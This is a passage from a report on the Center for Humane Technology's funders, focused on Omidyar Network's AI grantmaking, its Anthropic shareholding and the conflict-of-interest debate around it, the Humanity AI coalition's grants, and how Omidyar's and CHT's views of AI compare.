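The grants that don't mention AI may still have paid for most of CHT's AI work. Labels such as "sciences" look more like database categories than conditions on the money, and a general grant in 2023 went to an organisation that was moving to AI. But the labels don't show whether the donors gave because of AI. The clearest evidence that one did is Porticus's stated purpose, which mentions the talk.

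Most of CHT's money in the year of the talk came from other sources. The six largest grants that Grantable lists for 2023 total $3.15 million, about a third of CHT's contributions in the year to June 2023, even if all six arrived within that year. Some of the rest could have come from individual donors, whose names do not appear in the public tax returns.

CHT's earlier project grants were for the subjects it worked on at the time. Hewlett paid for work on social media and democracy in 2018, and the Argosy Foundation gave $75,000 for a misinformation project in 2022. The Ford Foundation's general support ended in December 2022, a month before the calls from the AI labs. Omidyar Network's last two payments also came before those calls. Granted AI lists them as $400,000 each in 2020 and 2021, both for general operating support, which gives the 2021 payment a second source besides Grantable.

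## Omidyar Network's own AI funding since 2023

Omidyar Network funded AI work before it funded CHT. In January 2017 it and Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, each put $10 million into a $27 million fund for AI ethics, according to Fortune's *LinkedIn and eBay Founders Launch $27 Million Fund to Tackle AI Ethics* (2017). Hoffman argued that AI could influence decisions in schools, hospitals and courts while the data and code behind them stayed largely invisible. Omidyar Network made its first grant to Tristan Harris's group eight months later, and "The AI Dilemma" came out in 2023.

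Omidyar Network made generative AI a separate priority in 2023. It consulted hundreds of people, from AI executives to artists, and set out its position that September in *Bending Generative AI's Trajectory Toward a Responsible Technology Future* (2023). It wanted many kinds of people to help design and govern AI, and it wanted AI to extend what workers can do without replacing them wholesale. It also argued that good regulation can encourage innovation. It warned that, by most accounts, society had only two or three years before the models became too sophisticated and too embedded to audit or inspect.

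### The $30 million programme

On 5 December 2023 Omidyar Network (2023) announced an initial $30 million for generative AI. The money was meant to involve more people in developing and debating AI, support competition with the dominant companies, and help workers share in the gains. According to Omidyar Network's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest*, the $30 million was part of a pledge of more than $200 million that ten foundations had made a month earlier alongside Vice President Kamala Harris.

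The table shows five grants from the list of current investments on Omidyar Network's website.

| Grantee | Amount | Approval date | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now | $100,000 | June 2023 | Policy research on oversight and the power of tech companies |
| Humane Intelligence | $200,000 | October 2023 | Audits and public tests of AI models |
| Economic Security Project Action | $400,000 | November 2023 | Proposals for AI governance, including publicly provided AI |
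| EleutherAI | $250,000 | December 2023 | Language models that anyone can download |
| AFL-CIO Working for America Institute | $250,000 | December 2023 | Probably the announced project to take workers' experiences of AI to lawmakers |

These grants total $1.2 million, or 4 per cent of the $30 million. The list does not show which other grants belong to the programme. Some of the money was for venture capital funds that back companies using AI in areas such as medical diagnosis and chip design. The June and October approvals came before the announcement, so the $30 million may include money that Omidyar Network had already committed.

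Later pledges are just as hard to add up. In May 2024, Omidyar Network joined the Kapor Foundation and the San Francisco Foundation in a $25 million commitment to equity in AI, according to PR Newswire's *National Funders Commit $25M* (2024). Some of that money could overlap with the $30 million.

Axios' *Scoop* (2023) reported that the programme put immediate AI risks before existential ones. Omidyar Network had commissioned focus groups to help it choose projects, and the participants wanted it to deal first with harms such as racial bias, deepfakes and the misuse of intellectual property. Tristan Harris had set bias and deepfakes aside in his talk nine months earlier. But Omidyar Network did not dismiss the more extreme dangers, since its September position paper had listed bioweapons among the harms to prevent.

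### The stake in Anthropic

In early 2024 Omidyar Network also bought shares in Anthropic, the AI developer that makes the chatbot Claude, from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Omidyar Network paid $1.5 million, and in the same sale the Ford Foundation paid $5 million and the Nathan Cummings Foundation $1 million, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*. ImpactAlpha, which covers investing for social benefit, discloses that Omidyar Network and Ford have sponsored its projects.

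The three bought just under 250,000 shares in all. Omidyar Network (2024) gives just under 50,000, which must be its own portion, because both figures imply a price of about $30 a share.

Mike Kubzansky, then Omidyar Network's chief executive, praised Anthropic's commitment to transparency, accountability and safety. Omidyar Network also liked the company's governance, in which a "long-term benefit trust" oversees some of the board seats and so limits the power of ordinary investors. A few months earlier, OpenAI's board had fired and then reinstated its chief executive, and Omidyar Network hoped that shareholders who cared about Anthropic's mission would help protect it. Kubzansky mainly asked that workers have a say when companies adopt AI.

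The company within Omidyar Network probably holds the shares, rather than the foundation, Omidyar Network Fund. The foundation's audited accounts show no purchases in 2024 of "Level 3" assets, which have no observable market price and usually include shares in private companies.

ImpactAlpha's *Impact investors seek to assert human agency over the future of AI* reports that the joint stake had risen about 30-fold in value by 2026. The article puts the original purchase at $5 million, which was Ford's part alone, but the growth rate should be the same for all three investors. At that rate, Omidyar Network's $1.5 million would have become about $45 million, almost twice what its foundation awarded in grants in 2025.

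That strengthens the objection that Omidyar Network pays groups to hold AI companies to account while standing to profit if one of those companies, Anthropic, succeeds. Humane Intelligence, for example, tests AI models, and AI Now campaigns against the concentration of power in the tech industry. Either might go easier on Anthropic to please a funder, and outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it had.

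Critics have made this objection most directly about journalism. In February 2026, *The Guardian* launched "Reworked", a series on AI and work, in partnership with Omidyar Network. It did not mention the Anthropic shares at first and later disclosed them without giving the size of the stake, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *The Guardian's Funding Relationship With Liberal Group Omidyar*. A director at the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, called failure to disclose such conflicts a clear violation of journalistic ethics. *The Guardian* replied that its funders have no influence over its reporters and editors. The Daily Caller News Foundation is also conservative and gets the year of Omidyar Network's founding wrong by two decades, but the disclosure it quotes supports its main point.

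The Associated Press (AP), which also receives Omidyar money for its AI coverage, reported on Omidyar Network's change of leadership in March 2026. The report, reproduced in Action News Jax's *A civil rights lawyer will lead the billionaire eBay founder's philanthropy* (2026), discusses Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration at some length. AP disclosed its own funding in the report, but it too left out its funder's shares in Anthropic.

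Omidyar Network and its partners told ImpactAlpha that their good name could help Anthropic look more responsible than it was, and that they would sell their shares if the company failed to live up to its values. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about reputation, but the conflict of interest remains because Omidyar Network gains from Anthropic's growth for as long as it holds the shares.

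A better defence is that shareholders can press a company from the inside. Susan Mac Cormac, a corporate governance lawyer, supports such investments, but in ImpactAlpha's *How impact investments in Anthropic can strengthen responsible innovation in tech* she stresses provisions that give the investors a say at board level. The three foundations got no special agreements with their shares, and they bought less than 1 per cent of the shares FTX sold. "We're under no illusions," Kubzansky said of their influence. Omidyar Network now says the investors help Anthropic keep its social commitments, but it gives no example of a decision they changed.

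### Humanity AI

Omidyar Network's largest AI project is Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million initiative that ten foundations launched on 14 October 2025 to give people outside Silicon Valley more say over AI. Omidyar Network and the MacArthur Foundation co-chair it, according to Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025). The other founding members are the Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Lumina, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment. Each member must make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, the humanities, labour and security.

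The $500 million includes both "aligned" grants that members make from their own budgets and their contributions to a pooled fund, which Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages as fiscal sponsor. The launch announcement doesn't list each member's share. An equal split would be $10 million a year each, more than two-fifths of what Omidyar Network's foundation awarded in 2025, so larger members such as Ford will probably give more.

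The pooled fund announced its first grants on 12 May 2026. They came to $8 million, with another $10 million set aside for an open competition. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) names only some of the recipients, but Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* has the full list. Ten organisations received $500,000 each:

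- AI Now Institute
- Center for Democracy and Technology
- Center on Resilience & Digital Justice
- Council on Foreign Relations, for its LEAD AI project
- Distributed AI Research Institute
- Kinfolk Tech
- Partnership on AI
- Pulitzer Center
- Student Defense
- TechEquity

The remaining $3 million is for AI Civics, a programme about how communities can influence AI. The research institute Data & Society leads it and is working first with the Digital Public Library of America.

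CHT is not among the recipients, and the list is complete because the amounts add up to the full $8 million. CHT is also missing from the MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*, which covers MacArthur's first aligned grants. MacArthur calls the eight grants listed there "representative", but they add up to exactly $10 million, so that list is probably complete too.

CHT does have a grant from one coalition member, the Packard Foundation. It began in 2025, when Humanity AI's members started making aligned grants. The grant is part of the coalition's $500 million if Packard counts it as aligned, but neither Packard's grant record nor the coalition's announcements identify it that way.

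Applications to the open competition closed on 21 October 2026, according to Humanity AI (2026). Grants range from $75,000 to $1 million. As a US charity, CHT could apply, but Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) asks for projects in which the people most affected by AI set the goals and lead the work. CHT's national campaigns, whose main spokespeople are technologists, would not fit that description well.

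### A new chief executive and a narrower mission

Michele Jawando, a civil rights lawyer and former Google executive, became Omidyar Network's chief executive in April 2026. She had been its president, and she replaced Kubzansky, who had led the organisation for more than eight years, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Omidyar Network Appoints Michele L. Jawando as Chief Executive Officer*. Kubzansky credited her with bringing funders that had done little on AI, such as Doris Duke and Lumina, into Humanity AI.

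In its report on her appointment, AP said that Omidyar Network had recently "refined its focus" to fill gaps in philanthropy's work on AI. The change began before she took over, since The 19th (2025) had reported a new mission in June 2025. In 2023 Omidyar Network described its work as responsible technology, a fairer form of capitalism and "cultures of belonging". It now has a single mission, to steer the digital revolution towards "shared power, prosperity, and possibility", and works mainly in the United States.

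It also lists what it won't fund, including projects that help people cope with the "downstream effects" of digital technology. Some of CHT's recent work is close to that category. The lawsuits over teenagers' deaths were about harm that had already happened, but CHT supported them partly to change how companies design chatbots.

Jawando plans to work with under-represented communities and state legislatures. She told AP that Omidyar Network would keep funding advocates of regulation despite President Trump's executive order curbing state AI rules. One of its partners, the Model Alliance, championed a New York law that requires fashion workers' consent before anyone makes a digital replica of them. Omidyar Network also wants to identify models for responsible data centres.

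### Two accounts of the AI problem

Omidyar Network worries mainly that a few companies will decide how AI works and keep most of the benefits. It therefore funds worker representation, rival models, public alternatives and independent audits. CHT worries more that the race between developers will lead to loss of control and harm to users, so it calls for liability, safer design and a negotiated slowdown.

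Omidyar Network and CHT differ most over competition. Omidyar Network wants more of it to weaken the dominant companies, while CHT sees it as the reason companies cut corners on safety. Both could be right, and strict safety rules could in principle apply to a market with many developers, but a slowdown becomes harder to negotiate as more companies have to agree to it.

The same difference appears with open models. Omidyar Network has funded EleutherAI, and Humanity AI's open competition gives priority to projects that use models with downloadable weights, the numbers a model learns in training. This is hard to reconcile with the proposal in "The AI Dilemma" that developers should know their customers, because a developer that publishes its weights can't know everyone who uses them.

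Omidyar Network and CHT still agree on a good deal. Both think society acted too late on social media or on digital technology generally, and should set rules for AI before coming to depend on it. Both want AI companies to be liable for harm. Omidyar Network warned in its 2023 position paper that AI could exploit loneliness, and CHT makes a similar argument about companion chatbots. At the launch of Humanity AI, Jawando told AP that most of what people are offered now is efficiency and "that's not flourishing" (The Marietta Times, 2025). CHT similarly calls for companies to design for well-being.

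Both also deny that AI's course is fixed. Jawando's slogan is "AI is not destiny, it is design", and Harris argues that changing companies' incentives would change the outcome. Their differences over AI are poor evidence about why the grants to CHT ended, because the last recorded payment came about two years before Omidyar Network published its position on generative AI.

Omidyar Network has since moved closer to the groups that worry most about extreme risks. It sits on the steering committee of the Pro-Human AI Coalition alongside the Future of Life Institute, which has also backed CHT's AI work. The coalition, an alliance of more than 50 organisations, wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair", which covers CHT's concern with control and Omidyar Network's with power.
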